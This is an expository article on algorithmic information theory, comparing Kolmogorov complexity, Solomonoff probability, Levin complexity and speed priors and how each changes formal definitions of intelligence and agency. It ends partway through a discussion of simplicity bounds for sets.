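# How the choice of complexity measure changes formal definitions of intelligence and agency

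## Four complexity measures and where definitions of intelligence use them

A formal definition of intelligence or agency is a mathematical rule that takes a description of a system's behaviour and returns a number for how intelligent the system is, or how probable it is that the system is pursuing a goal. A system can do well in one situation and badly in another, and there are infinitely many situations in which to test it. Any given behaviour also fits infinitely many goals, most of them absurd. An average can't weight infinitely many situations or goals equally, so the definition has to give some more weight than others.

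The usual choice is to give simpler items more weight, which is a numerical form of Occam's razor. This requires a measure of simplicity. Algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov began in the 1960s, provides several. In all of them, an object is simple if some short computer program produces it. They differ in whether a slow program counts for less than a fast one, and in whether only the best program counts or every program that produces the object does. The four that matter most for definitions of intelligence are Kolmogorov complexity, Solomonoff probability, Levin complexity and the speed prior, which has two versions.

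The choice of complexity measure determines which explanation of a given piece of data counts as the simplest, so it affects every part of a definition that relies on simplicity. Some of the measures are also impossible to compute, which makes it harder to turn a definition into a test. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) identifies a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity as the main thing missing from one such test, and suggests Levin's measure.

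### Policies, environments and goals

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter explain the basic setting with a game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent and each guess is an action. Everything else is the environment, which receives the action and returns an observation (how the coins landed) and a reward (a dollar or nothing).

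An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation from the past actions and observations. If each observation is the number of heads from tossing two fair coins, the rule is short: the probability is 1/4 for no heads, 1/2 for one and 1/4 for two, regardless of what happened before. The rule can also depend on the entire history. For example, an environment might switch to weighted coins after the player wins twice in a row.

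A policy is the same kind of rule, but for the agent. It gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, from everything the agent has seen and done so far. "Always guess one" is a policy, and with fair coins it earns fifty cents a round on average, which is the best anyone can do. A policy that keeps a tally of heads and changes its guess when the coins look biased will do better with biased coins. A lookup table, a neural network and a person pressing buttons all have the same policy if they respond in the same way to every possible history. Many different programs can therefore carry out a single policy, some short, some fast, and the complexity measures differ in which of those programs they use to determine the policy's complexity.

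A utility function assigns each history a number for how well it satisfies some goal. Legg and Hutter build the goal into the environment, which returns a reward with each observation, so changing the payoffs makes a different environment. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) separates the goal from the environment, which returns only observations, and uses a utility function to map the history so far to a number between 0 and 1. Both conventions can describe the coin game, but the second lets a researcher hold the environment fixed and ask which goal best explains what a player did.

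The value of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward. If the interaction never ends, that total may be infinite. Two common ways to keep it finite are to discount later rewards and to bound the total. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a reward of 0.7 ten steps ahead is worth about 0.42 now. Legg and Hutter reject discounting because the factor is an arbitrary choice of how far ahead an agent should look. They instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed one.

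### Programs and the machines that run them

Environments, policies and utility functions are all rules, and a rule that a computer can follow can be written as a program. A measure of simplicity for programs therefore applies to all three.

The standard model of a computer is the Turing machine, an imaginary device with a finite table of instructions and one or more tapes divided into cells. At each step it reads the cells under its heads, and the table determines what it writes there, which way the heads move and which instruction state comes next. Given enough time, this simple device can do anything a known computer can do. A universal machine is a Turing machine that can imitate all the others. It reads a description of another machine followed by that machine's input, and produces the output that machine would have produced. All four measures require choosing one universal machine,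 often called the "reference machine" and written here as $U$.

Programs for $U$ are strings of bits. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, requires the machine to be self-delimiting. It reads one bit at a time, as needed, and must determine from those bits alone when the program is over, with no end marker. As a result, no complete program is the beginning of another.

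If the machine reads coin flips instead of a written program, the chance that the flips begin with a particular program $p$ is $2^{-|p|}$, where $|p|$ is the program's length in bits, because each further bit halves the chance. No program is the beginning of another, so these events never overlap and their chances add up to at most one (Kraft's inequality), which allows $2^{-|p|}$ to serve as a probability. If every string of bits were a program, the chances of the two one-bit programs would add up to one, as would those of the four two-bit programs, and so on for every length, so the total would be infinite.

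The condition can make programs slightly longer. A patternless string of $n$ bits needs a program of up to about $n + 2\log_2 n$ bits instead of $n$, because the program has to include information about its own length. For a string of a million bits, this adds about 40 bits.

To predict a stream of data, researchers use a closely related machine called the monotone machine. It writes its output from left to right, never erases anything, and may go on writing forever. A program produces the string $x$ if the machine has printed $x$ by the time it has read exactly that program, even if more output follows.

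### Kolmogorov complexity and the invariance theorem

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces an object:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, |p| : U(p) = x \,\}$$

*Algorithmic information theory* (Hutter, 2007) compares two 64-bit strings. The first is "01" repeated 32 times, which a program of a few instructions can print. The second looks like the record of 64 coin tosses, and presumably no program that prints it is much shorter than the string itself. This measure counts only the length of a program, not how long it takes to run.

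To apply $K$ to something other than a string, we encode it as a string. Legg and Hutter list the computable environments as $\mu_1, \mu_2, \mu_3$ and so on, in an order that a program can generate, and define an environment's complexity as $K$ of its number in the list.

The obvious worry is that $K$ depends on the machine. A programming language with a built-in command for the digits of π makes those digits look simpler than they do in a language without one. The invariance theorem limits the damage, and its proof is short. Take a second universal machine $V$. Because $V$ is universal, there is some program $q$ that makes it imitate $U$. Put $q$ in front of the shortest program for $x$ on $U$, and $V$ will produce $x$. Hence

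$$K_V(x) \le K_U(x) + |q|$$

and the same argument with the machines exchanged gives a bound in the other direction. The length of $q$ has nothing to do with $x$, so a change of machine shifts $K$ by at most a constant that is the same for all objects. In the version that Gács proves for ordinary, non-self-delimiting programs, the constant is twice the length of the description of the imitated machine, because he follows each bit of that description with a flag bit that marks whether more is to come.

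How much this result helps depends on how $K$ is used. Legg and Hutter regard $K$ as nearly independent of the machine and expect the constant to be small for any reasonable one. Gács points out that for every string there is some perfectly good universal machine on which its complexity (in the ordinary version) is zero, and that a uniform limit on the constants requires a limit on the size of the machine's instruction table. For a string of a billion bits, a constant of a thousand is negligible. But a definition that gives each object the weight $2^{-K}$ turns an additive constant in $K$ into a multiplicative one, so ten extra bits make the weight 1,024 times smaller. The objects that dominate a weighted sum also have short descriptions, for which the constant is proportionally large. The theorem therefore supports claims about what happens as objects grow more complex, but doesn't guarantee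 which of two short programs is shorter.

### Computable, lower semicomputable, limit-computable

No program can compute $K$ for every string, and none can compute Solomonoff's measure either. Uncomputability comes in degrees, which Leike and Hutter (2015) rank on a standard scale in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. Three levels of this scale are enough for most purposes.

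A quantity is computable if some program can deliver it to any accuracy one cares to name, and then stop.

It is lower semicomputable if some program can approximate it from below, even if there is no way to compute how close the approximation is. For example, one can approximate the number of programs under 100 bits that eventually halt by running them all in parallel and counting those that have halted. The count never decreases and eventually reaches the right answer, but the procedure cannot determine when it has done so. $K$ is instead approximated from above. The length of the shortest program found so far that prints the string is always an upper bound, but a shorter program that is still running may yet print it.

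The weakest of the three grades is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that may rise and fall but eventually settle, with no signal that they have settled. Leike and Hutter compare this to an anytime algorithm, which a user can interrupt at any point for a provisional answer. A typical example is a ratio of two lower semicomputable quantities, because the approximations of the numerator and denominator both increase, so the ratio can move either way. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal theory of learning should be at least limit-computable, because no ordinary machine can even approximate anything beyond that grade, and an ideal that can't be approximated has no practical use.

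### Solomonoff probability

Where Kolmogorov asked for the shortest program, Solomonoff asked how likely a random program is to do the job. The measure comes in two forms. For a finite object, $m(x)$ is the chance that a self-delimiting universal machine, reading coin flips, stops with $x$ as its output. For a stream of data, $M(x)$ is the chance that the output of a universal monotone machine begins with $x$. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, write it as

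$$M(x) = \sum_{p \to x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where the arrow means that $p$ produces $x$ in the monotone sense.

We need both $m$ and $M$, as a string of $n$ zeros shows. The values of $m$ over all finite strings sum to at most one, so $m(0^n)$ must approach zero as $n$ grows. But $M(0^n)$ never drops below a fixed positive number, because a single short program that prints zeros forever contributes its full weight at every length. So $m$ is the right measure for a complete object, such as the code of an environment or a goal, and $M$ is the right one for observations that keep arriving. The predicted probability that a 1 follows the string $x$ is $M(x1)/M(x)$.

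Some programs print $x$ and then nothing more, so $M(x0) + M(x1)$ can be less than $M(x)$. Mathematicians call a probability assignment that can fall short in this way a semimeasure. Leike and Hutter explain that $M$ is lower semicomputable because one can run all programs in parallel and, each time a program $p$ finishes printing $x$, add $2^{-|p|}$ to a running total.

$M$ also has a second form, closer to what definitions of intelligence use, which is a weighted average of the predictions of many hypotheses about how the data arise. The hypotheses are a list of every lower semicomputable semimeasure $\nu$, each with weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds its universal mixture this way, taking $K(\nu)$ to be the complexity of the hypothesis's number in the list. In sequence prediction, the mixture differs from $M$ by at most a constant factor, which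 is why researchers commonly substitute one for the other, as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes. The coding theorem connects $K$ and Solomonoff's measure just as closely for single finite objects, since it shows that $K(x)$ equals $-\log_2 m(x)$ up to a constant.

### Charging for time

Leonid Levin's measure puts running time on the bill:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, |p| + \log_2 t(p,x) \,\}$$

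Here $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $U$ takes to get from $p$ to $x$. Doubling the running time counts as much as adding one bit to the program.

Levin complexity uses the logarithm of running time because this makes it the logarithm of how long a blind search takes to find the object. Suppose the search runs all programs at once and gives each program $p$ the fraction $2^{-|p|}$ of the available time, so that shorter programs get more. A program that produces $x$ in $t$ steps of its own will finish when the whole search has used about $2^{|p|} \cdot t$ steps, and the logarithm of that number is $|p| + \log_2 t$. The logarithm also balances running time sensibly against program length. Finding an $n$-bit answer by trying all $2^n$ candidates adds roughly $n$ bits to the complexity through running time, and writing the answer into the program would add $n$ bits through length.

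The invariance theorem is weaker here because simulating one universal machine on another takes time. Filan and colleagues assume that the slowdown is polynomial, which can multiply the logarithm of the running time as well as add a constant to it. If the simulation squares the running time, a time term of 40 bits becomes 80.

A speed prior corresponds to $Kt$ as Solomonoff's $M$ corresponds to $K$. Jürgen Schmidhuber devised the original. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) starts from the possibility that a machine with limited resources computes our data. He therefore postulates that the total probability of everything that no method can compute within time $t$ should be at most inversely proportional to $t$. For example, all the strings that take a million steps or more to compute must share at most on the order of a millionth of the probability.

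He then gives a procedure that has this property. It starts with a time budget of one step. Whenever the steps taken exceed the budget, it tosses a coin and either doubles the budget on heads or quits on tails. Whenever the machine needs a program bit that does not exist yet, the procedure chooses the bit with another toss and halves the budget. The speed prior of $x$ is the chance that the output of this procedure begins with $x$.

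One can read off roughly what weight a given program receives. Its bits come up with probability $2^{-|p|}$. To run for $t$ steps the procedure needs about $\log_2 t$ doublings, and it needs $|p|$ more to make good the halvings, each of which takes a lucky toss. So the length enters twice and the time once. Filan and colleagues reach the same form from a different definition. They split a search through all programs into phases, where phase $i$ runs each program of length at most $i$ for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, and set

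$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where $p \to_i x$ means that $p$ produces $x$ in phase $i$. A program first succeeds in the phase whose number is its length plus the logarithm of its running time, rounded up, and it succeeds again in every later phase, which doubles its total contribution. Up to a constant factor, then,

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

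and the proof shows that the factor lies between one and two.

Filan and colleagues also introduce a second version, in which the length counts once:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

Each term is 2 to the power of minus the program's Levin cost. They prove that $S_{Kt}$ satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate. For strings that no program can print within $t$ steps, every term has a denominator larger than $t$ and the numerators add up to at most one, so the sum is less than $1/t$. They also show that if some program prints an endless sequence, the contribution from programs that are slower by an ever-growing factor becomes negligible as the sequence gets longer. Both speed priors are semimeasures, like $M$. They are also computable, unlike $M$, though neither can be computed in polynomial time.

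### One program or all of them

Apart from how they treat time, the measures fall into two families. $K$ and $Kt$ depend only on the single best program for an object, while $M$ and the speed priors sum over every program that produces it. The sum matters when an explanation leaves a choice open. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives the choice of a coordinate system as a possible example. A physical theory written as a program has to fix its coordinates, and if any of a thousand choices leads to the same observations, there are a thousand programs for the same theory. None of them is especially short, but a random program has a thousand chances to match one of them, so a sum gives the theory more weight than any one of these programs would alone.

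An invented example shows all the differences. Suppose a string has three explanations, and all other programs for it are too long to matter. Explanation A is a single 20-bit program that takes $2^{40}$ steps, about a trillion. Explanation B is a single 40-bit program that takes only $2^{10}$ steps. Explanation C is a theory with ten bits of free choice, which gives $2^{10}$ = 1,024 programs, each 38 bits long and taking $2^{20}$ steps.

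| Measure | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K$ (shortest program) | 20 | 40 | 38 | A |
| $M$ (total weight) | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-40}$ | $2^{10} \cdot 2^{-38} = 2^{-28}$ | A |
| $Kt$ (length + log time) | 20 + 40 = 60 | 40 + 10 = 50 | 38 + 20 = 58 | B |
| $S_{Kt}$ (total weight) | $2^{-20} / 2^{40} = 2^{-60}$ | $2^{-40} / 2^{10} = 2^{-50}$ | $2^{10} \cdot 2^{-38} / 2^{20} = 2^{-48}$ | C |
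| $S_{\text{Fast}}$ (total weight) | $2^{-40} / 2^{40} = 2^{-80}$ | $2^{-80} / 2^{10} = 2^{-90}$ | $2^{10} \cdot 2^{-76} / 2^{20} = 2^{-86}$ | A |

$K$ puts A first because A is 18 bits shorter than its nearest rival and time is free. $M$ agrees. The 1,024 programs of C bring it from $2^{-38}$ up to $2^{-28}$, as though it were a single program of 28 bits, but that still leaves it 256 times lighter than A. With more than $2^{18}$ such programs C would overtake A in the sum, while $K$ would go on ranking A first however many there were. (The coding theorem restricts how far this kind of disagreement can go, since an object with a great many longish programs must also have a short one.)

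Under $Kt$ the order changes. A is 20 bits shorter than B but takes $2^{30}$ times as long to run, which adds 30 bits, so B has the lowest value, 50. C has a value of 58, because $Kt$ is computed from a single program. $S_{Kt}$ weights length and time as $Kt$ does but sums over programs. C's 1,024 copies therefore raise its weight from $2^{-58}$ to $2^{-48}$, four times the weight of B.

In the last row, $S_{\text{Fast}}$ surprisingly ranks the slowest explanation, A, first, despite its name. The doubled exponent makes A's 20 bits of saved length count as 40, which outweighs the 30 bits of extra time. Relative to length, $S_{\text{Fast}}$ gives time half as much weight as $S_{Kt}$ does. A leads C by a factor of 64, so the constant of at most two in the formula cannot change the result.

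If the explanations disagree about what comes next, the choice of measure determines the prediction. Suppose A continues the string with a 0, while B and C continue it with a 1, and that this adds a negligible number of bits and steps. Under $M$, A has 99.6 per cent of the total weight, so $M$ predicts a 0 with near certainty. Under $S_{Kt}$, C has about 80 per cent, B about 20 per cent and A only 0.02 per cent, so $S_{Kt}$ predicts a 1 with near certainty. $S_{\text{Fast}}$ predicts a 0 with 98 per cent probability.

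In any real case, the figures would depend on the reference machine, and some margins here are small. Adding two bits to each of C's programs would cancel its lead over B under $S_{Kt}$. So the example proves that the measures can give different results for a single string, but it is not evidence of how often they do.

### Where a definition uses a measure

A definition of intelligence or agency can use a complexity measure to weight environments, to weight goals, or to penalize policies for their complexity.

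The best-known use of a complexity measure is to weight environments. Legg and Hutter score an agent by its expected reward summed over all computable environments, each weighted by $2^{-K(\mu)}$. In one variant of the coin game, both coins land heads in every 97th round. If the shortest program for this variant is ten bits longer than the one for the plain game, its weight is 1,024 times smaller. An agent that never notices the pattern therefore loses almost nothing in its score, much less than one that fails at the plain game. In a third version, the coins could follow a sequence generated by a very short program with an enormous running time. This game has a high weight under $K$, but replacing $K$ with $Kt$ would lower the weight so much that skill at the game would hardly affect the score.

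Inferring a system's goal from its behaviour requires a prior weight on each possible goal. Orseau and colleagues use a toy world in which a yellow triangle moves about a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle heads straight for the red balloon, its goal may be to reach red, to reach red this time and blue on all later occasions, or to trace exactly the path it took. All three goals fit the behaviour, and more footage of the same trip would not distinguish them, so the choice depends on their prior weights. A weight of $2^{-\text{length}}$ favours the first goal, because the other two take longer to describe. In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues consider only four goals and weight them equally. They use Solomonoff's prior for the general case, where any computable reward function is a candidate.

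The complexity of a policy is the complexity of the behaviour itself, without reference to a goal. Orseau and colleagues call a system described directly by its input-output rule a "device", and they weight each device by 2 to the power of minus the length of its description. Their example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program. Its description as a device is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but a few words are enough to describe it as something that wants to win at go. A much shorter goal-based description is a reason to call a system an agent.

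A policy's complexity depends heavily on whether the measure counts computation time, and on whether it applies to that exact behaviour or to any behaviour that performs as well. Perfect chess has a short program that encodes the rules, examines every position that could arise, and picks a move that leads to the best result. Measured by $K$, perfect chess is therefore a far simpler policy than the play of a strong but fallible neural network with millions of stored numbers. $Kt$ counts time but barely changes this comparison. If the exhaustive search took $2^{200}$ steps, which no computer could carry out, $Kt$ would add only 200 bits, or 25 bytes.

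## When a short description and a high probability amount to the same thing

For a single finite object, it hardly matters whether a definition uses only the shortest program, as $K$ does, or adds up all the programs, as $m$ does. The coding theorem states that

$$K(x) = -\log_2 m(x) + O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ stands for an error that never exceeds some fixed number of bits, whatever $x$ is. In terms of weights, $2^{-K(x)}$ and $m(x)$ differ by at most a constant factor. The theorem fails, or nobody has proved it, for several close relatives of $K$ and $m$ that definitions of intelligence also use.

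### Why many long programs guarantee a short one

One half of the theorem is immediate. The shortest program for $x$ contributes $2^{-K(x)}$ to the sum, so $m(x)$ is at least that large. The other half is that an object with high probability must have a short program. This is less obvious, because the probability could come from a huge number of long programs. Gács proves it by constructing the short program.

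The construction divides up the interval from 0 to 1. Each program corresponds to the interval of numbers whose binary digits after the point begin with the program's bits. A program of $k$ bits has an interval of length $2^{-k}$, and the intervals of two programs overlap only if one program is the beginning of the other. So to give $x$ a program of about $k$ bits, it is enough to reserve an interval of length $2^{-k}$ that no other object uses.

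Because $m$ isn't computable, the construction can't calculate every $m(x)$ and cut the line to match. Instead, it approximates $m$ from below, as in the approximation of $M$, by running all programs in parallel and keeping a running total for each object. Whenever the total for $x$ rises past a power of one half, the construction cuts a new piece off the line, half as long as the largest power just passed, and labels it $x$. If the total for $x$ ends up slightly above 1/16, for example, $x$ gets at most one piece each of length 1/32, 1/64 and so on. These add up to no more than 1/16, which is less than $m(x)$. Since the values of $m(x)$ for all objects add up to at most one, the line never runs out.

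The longest piece for $x$ has a length of at least $m(x)/4$. A program's stretch can begin only at certain points, but there is always one that fits inside the piece and covers at least a quarter of it. That program has at most $-\log_2 m(x) + 4$ bits. To decode it, a special machine repeats the construction until it cuts the piece containing the program's stretch, then prints that piece's label. $U$ needs a fixed prefix to simulate this machine, and the prefix's length accounts for the rest of the constant.

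If we remove explanation A from the earlier example, most of the string's probability comes from C, which has 1,024 programs of 38 bits each. Their total weight is $2^{-28}$, so the theorem guarantees a program of at most about 32 bits on the special machine. Running that program on $U$ requires adding the prefix, and if the prefix is longer than six bits, the result is no shorter than the original programs. The theorem is therefore of little use at this scale, but it is useful for an object with $2^{1000}$ programs of 2,000 bits each, which must also have a program of about 1,000 bits, give or take a constant.

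An object normally has many programs. Gács shows that the number of $n$-bit programs for $x$ is $2^{n-K(x,n)}$ up to a constant factor, where $K(x,n)$ is the complexity of the pair. Adding filler bits that the machine reads and ignores turns a short program into many long ones. The number of *shortest* programs, by contrast, has an upper limit that is the same for every object.

The guaranteed program may be very slow, because it has to repeat the parallel search. If the search gives each 38-bit program the fraction $2^{-38}$ of its time, and C's programs need $2^{20}$ steps each, the search takes about $2^{58}$ steps to finish them. Levin's measure adds a program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so the new program scores 28 + 58 = 86 bits, ignoring constants, compared with 38 + 20 = 58 for each original program. Sometimes a faster program exists. If C is a theory with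 ten free bits and every setting works, a program can set them all to zero and run as fast as before. But the theorem also covers objects whose programs have nothing visible in common, and for those the construction provides only the slow search.

Some objects have short programs that cannot finish in any reasonable amount of time. Suppose all programs are numbered, and the "halting sequence" has a 1 for each program that eventually halts and a 0 for each that doesn't. A short program can produce the first million digits. It contains the number of 1s, which takes 20 bits, runs the million programs in parallel until that many have halted, and fills in zeros for the rest. As the number of digits grows, however, the running time grows faster than any function a program can compute. Charles Bennett called such sequences "deep". *Relativized depth* (Bienvenu, Delle Rose and Merkle, 2021) defines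 a sequence as deep if imposing any computable time limit makes the shortest program for its first $n$ digits longer, by an amount that grows without bound as $n$ increases. The halting sequence is deep, while computable sequences and random ones are not.

### Streams of data

When observations keep arriving, $M$ replaces $m$, and $Km(x)$, the length of the shortest program whose output begins with $x$, replaces $K(x)$. Again, $Km(x)$ can't be smaller than $-\log_2 M(x)$. Levin conjectured that the two agree up to a constant, and Gács disproved this in *On the relation between descriptional complexity and algorithmic probability* (1983).

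The proof for finite objects breaks down because the values of $M$ add up to far more than one. The two strings of length one can have a total probability close to one, and so can the four strings of length two, and so on. The line is therefore too short to give every string a separate piece. The piece for 010 has to lie inside the piece for 01, so the construction must place a string before it has computed which continuations will gain weight later.

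The gap is small compared with the length of the string. With $k = -\log_2 M(x)$, rounded to a whole number, the upper bound that Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, quotes is

$$Km(x) \le k + Km(k) + O(1)$$

This is because a program can begin by specifying $k$. The machine then has to search only strings with a probability of about $2^{-k}$ or more. At most about $2^k$ of these can differ without one being a prefix of another, so $k$ further bits are enough to identify one. Specifying $k$ takes about $\log_2 k + 2\log_2\log_2 k$ bits. For a string with $M(x) = 2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, this limits the gap to about 29 bits plus a constant.

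Gács showed that for infinitely many strings the gap exceeds a version of the inverse Ackermann function of the string's length. This function tends to infinity, but so slowly that it stays in single digits for any practical length. *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability* (2009), by Adam Day, recounts this result and raises the lower bound to a function of the order of $\log\log n$, where $n$ is the length. For a million bits, $\log\log n$ is about 4, ignoring constant factors.

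A difference of 29 bits is tiny next to a million bits, but it changes a probability by a factor of about half a billion. A definition that scores data by the single shortest program can therefore give quite different odds from one that uses $M$, and no fixed factor limits the difference.

A similar failure appears in *Universal probability-free prediction* (Vovk and Pavlovic, 2016), which develops a theory of prediction without statistical assumptions. In this theory, a "law of nature" is a set of finite records of observations that the law forbids. Some program must be able to list the set, and no forbidden record may be the beginning of another. A record's complexity is that of the simplest law that forbids it, so a record with low complexity is surprising. In place of $m$, Vovk and Pavlovic use the largest lower semicomputable function whose values add up to at most one along any single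 endless record. They call it a time semimeasure, where "time" means the order of the observations, not running time. They prove that its negative logarithm differs from the record's complexity by at most a logarithmic term.

Alexander Shen pointed out that a constant isn't enough. Take the records that consist of $n$ As, one B and then $k$ more As, with $k$ running from 1 to $n$. For a given $n$, these all lie along one endless record, so a time semimeasure can give each of them $1/n$. It can do this for every $n$ at once, because the position of the B keeps the groups apart. If the coding theorem held, each record would need a law with a weight of at least $1/(cn)$ for some fixed $c$, where a law of complexity $m$ has weight $2^{-m}$. The $n$ laws in a group must all be different, since no law may forbid both a record and its continuation. So for every $n$, at least $n$ laws would have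 weight $1/(cn)$ or more, and the $n$th heaviest law would have at least that weight. The total weight of the laws would then be at least $\frac{1}{c}(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots)$, which is infinite, but that total can be at most one.

This argument doesn't depend on strange or uncomputable records. Mikhail Andreev later proved, with much more effort, that the theorem also fails for an intermediate version of the complexity. The coding theorem therefore has to be proved separately for each measure that follows the pattern of $m$ and $K$.

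### Charging for running time

Levin complexity gives a lower bound on one speed prior and an upper bound on the other. $S_{Kt}$ is at least $2^{-Kt(x)}$ because the best program alone contributes that much to the sum. $S_{\text{Fast}}$ is at most $2 \cdot 2^{-Kt(x)}$ because no program produces $x$ before phase $Kt(x)$, the programs that succeed in any one phase have a total weight of at most one, and each phase counts half as much as the one before. Schmidhuber obtains essentially the same upper bound for the original speed prior.

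A high value of $S_{\text{Fast}}$ therefore guarantees a program that is both short and fast. But a short, fast program does not guarantee a high $S_{\text{Fast}}$, because $S_{\text{Fast}}$ counts length twice. For example, a patternless string of $n$ bits has a Levin complexity of about $n$ but an $S_{\text{Fast}}$ of only about $2^{-2n}$. For $S_{Kt}$, the difficulty is whether having many programs with a moderately high sum of length and log runtime guarantees one with a low sum. The coding theorem resolves the corresponding question for $K$. In the example, C came first under $S_{Kt}$ because it had 1,024 programs, but B came first under $Kt$ because none of C's programs had a low sum.

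Complexity theorists have studied a closely related question in which the probability comes from a fast sampler, a randomised algorithm that takes a number $n$ and outputs an $n$-bit string in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. Suppose the sampler outputs $x$ with probability at least $\delta$. By the coding theorem, $K(x)$ is at most $\log_2(1/\delta)$ plus a constant that depends on the sampler. Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, report that nobody knows whether $Kt(x)$ has a similar bound. Antunes and Fortnow proved that $Kt(x) \le \log_2(1/\delta) + O(\log n)$, but only under the unproven assumption that some problems solvable in exponential time require exponentially large circuits, even when the circuits may use certain powerful extra components.

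Randomised programs make an unconditional result possible. Let $rKt(x)$ be the Levin complexity of $x$ when the program may toss coins and has to print $x$ with a probability of at least 2/3. Lu, Oliveira and Marius Zimand proved in 2022 that

$$rKt(x) \le 2\log_2(1/\delta) + O\big(\log n + (\log\log(1/\delta))^2\big)$$

A simple scheme shows how a factor of two can arise. The program runs the sampler somewhat more than $1/\delta$ times, so that $x$ very probably appears. The running time adds about $\log_2(1/\delta)$ to the complexity. Many other strings will appear too, possibly about $1/\delta$ of them, so the program also needs a fingerprint of about $\log_2(1/\delta)$ bits to identify $x$. If the rule for computing fingerprints has a short description, the total is about $2\log_2(1/\delta)$. For a string with probability $2^{-100}$, the total would be about 200 bits, whereas $K$ would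 be about 100.

Whether the factor of two can be improved depends partly on pseudorandomness. A pseudorandom generator stretches a random seed of $\ell$ bits into a longer string that fast tests can't distinguish from coin tosses. Anyone can break a generator in roughly $2^\ell$ steps by trying every seed. If some generators resist every substantially faster attack, then the factor of two is the best possible for an *efficient* coding theorem, meaning one that comes with a fast method for compressing $x$.

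The generator is a sampler, and each of its outputs has a probability of at least $2^{-\ell}$. Suppose a fast method could compress these outputs to an $rKt$ of $1.9\,\ell$. Typical outputs need programs of about $\ell$ bits, because there are too few shorter programs to cover them, so the programs could run for at most about $2^{0.9\ell}$ steps. An attacker could then compress a given string, run the resulting program for that many steps, and check whether it outputs the original string. Outputs of the generator would pass and nearly all truly random strings would fail, so the attacker would have broken the generator much faster than by trying every seed. This argument doesn't apply to a theorem that only asserts that a short program exists, and Lu and Oliveira list a factor of one for that case as an open problem.

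The factor does fall to one if the program can use a random string that is available to everyone. Let $pK^t(x)$ be the smallest $k$ such that, for at least two thirds of all random strings, some $k$-bit program turns the random string into $x$ within $t$ steps. If the sampler takes $T$ steps, then for a suitable $t$ polynomial in $T$,

$$pK^t(x) \le \log_2(1/\delta) + O(\log T)$$

This bound requires no unproven assumption, but the program may change with the random string, so $x$ may have no single short description.

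Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima (2024), in *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, studied the more natural measure $rK^t(x)$, the length of the shortest single program that tosses its own coins and prints $x$ within $t$ steps with a probability of at least 2/3. In 2024 it was still an open question whether every fast sampler has a coding theorem for this measure with a polynomial time limit. They settled an average-case version for conditional probabilities, in which a sampler $D$ produces a pair $(x,y)$ and the program receives $y$ for free. The claim is that for every fast sampler there is a polynomial $p$ such that, for infinitely many $n$ and nearly all pairs,

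$$rK^{p(n)}(x \mid y) \le \log_2\frac{1}{D(x \mid y)} + \log_2 p(n)$$

This holds if and only if one-way functions do not exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, and encryption and digital signatures depend on such functions.

Let $f$ be a one-way function that never sends two inputs to the same output, and let the sampler pick $x$ at random and set $y = f(x)$. Given $y$, only one $x$ is possible, so its conditional probability is one, and under the bound a program of only about $\log_2 p(n)$ bits should produce $x$ from $y$. A short program can do this slowly by trying every $x$ until $f(x) = y$, but a short, fast program would invert $f$ efficiently, which contradicts $f$ being one-way. Predicting the next observation from a history is also a conditional problem, so if cryptography is secure, some histories almost determine the next observation, but no short, fast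 program can produce it.

The coding theorem still holds under a time limit when the decoder doesn't have to search. Levin proved this for distributions in which one can quickly compute the total probability of all strings that come before $x$ in alphabetical order. That total gives the position of $x$'s piece on the line, so a fast program can find that piece without searching.

### Sets of objects

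A definition may also concern a whole set, such as all the goals that fit some behaviour. The coding theorem covers only single objects, and a set can have a high total probability even when every member is complex.

A set of strings can have a fairly high total probability even if none of its members has a short description. One example is the set of $n$-bit strings whose Kolmogorov complexity is at least $n$. At least half of all $n$-bit strings qualify, because Kraft's inequality implies that at most $2^{n-1}$ programs are shorter than $n$ bits. Every $n$-bit string also has a program of about $n + K(n)$ bits, which specifies the length and then copies the string. Each member therefore has a probability of at least about $2^{-n-K(n)}$, and with $2^{n-1}$ or more members, the total is near $2^{-K(n)}$. For $n$ equal to a million, $K(n)$ is at most about 29 plus a constant. A random program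 is thus about as likely to print *some* member of this set as it is to print one particular object whose shortest description is 29 bits, yet even the simplest member needs at least a million bits. Vanessa Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence, $g$, has one version based on the simplest policy in a set and another based on the set's total probability, and the two give different results for a set like this one.

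No short program can list the members of this set of complex strings. If one could, a slightly longer program could print the first string listed and stop, which would give that string a short description. More generally, if a program of $q$ bits can list a set's members, the simplest member has a complexity of at most $q$ plus a constant, so the gap can't be much larger than $q$. Listing the complex strings is harder because we can rule out a candidate when a short program prints it, but no finite amount of running programs confirms that a candidate belongs.

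Levin (2014), in *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements*, turned this into a general bound for finite sets. Writing $m(D)$ for the total probability of a set $D$,

$$\min_{x \in D} K(x) \lesssim -\log_2 m(D) + I(D : \mathcal{H})$$

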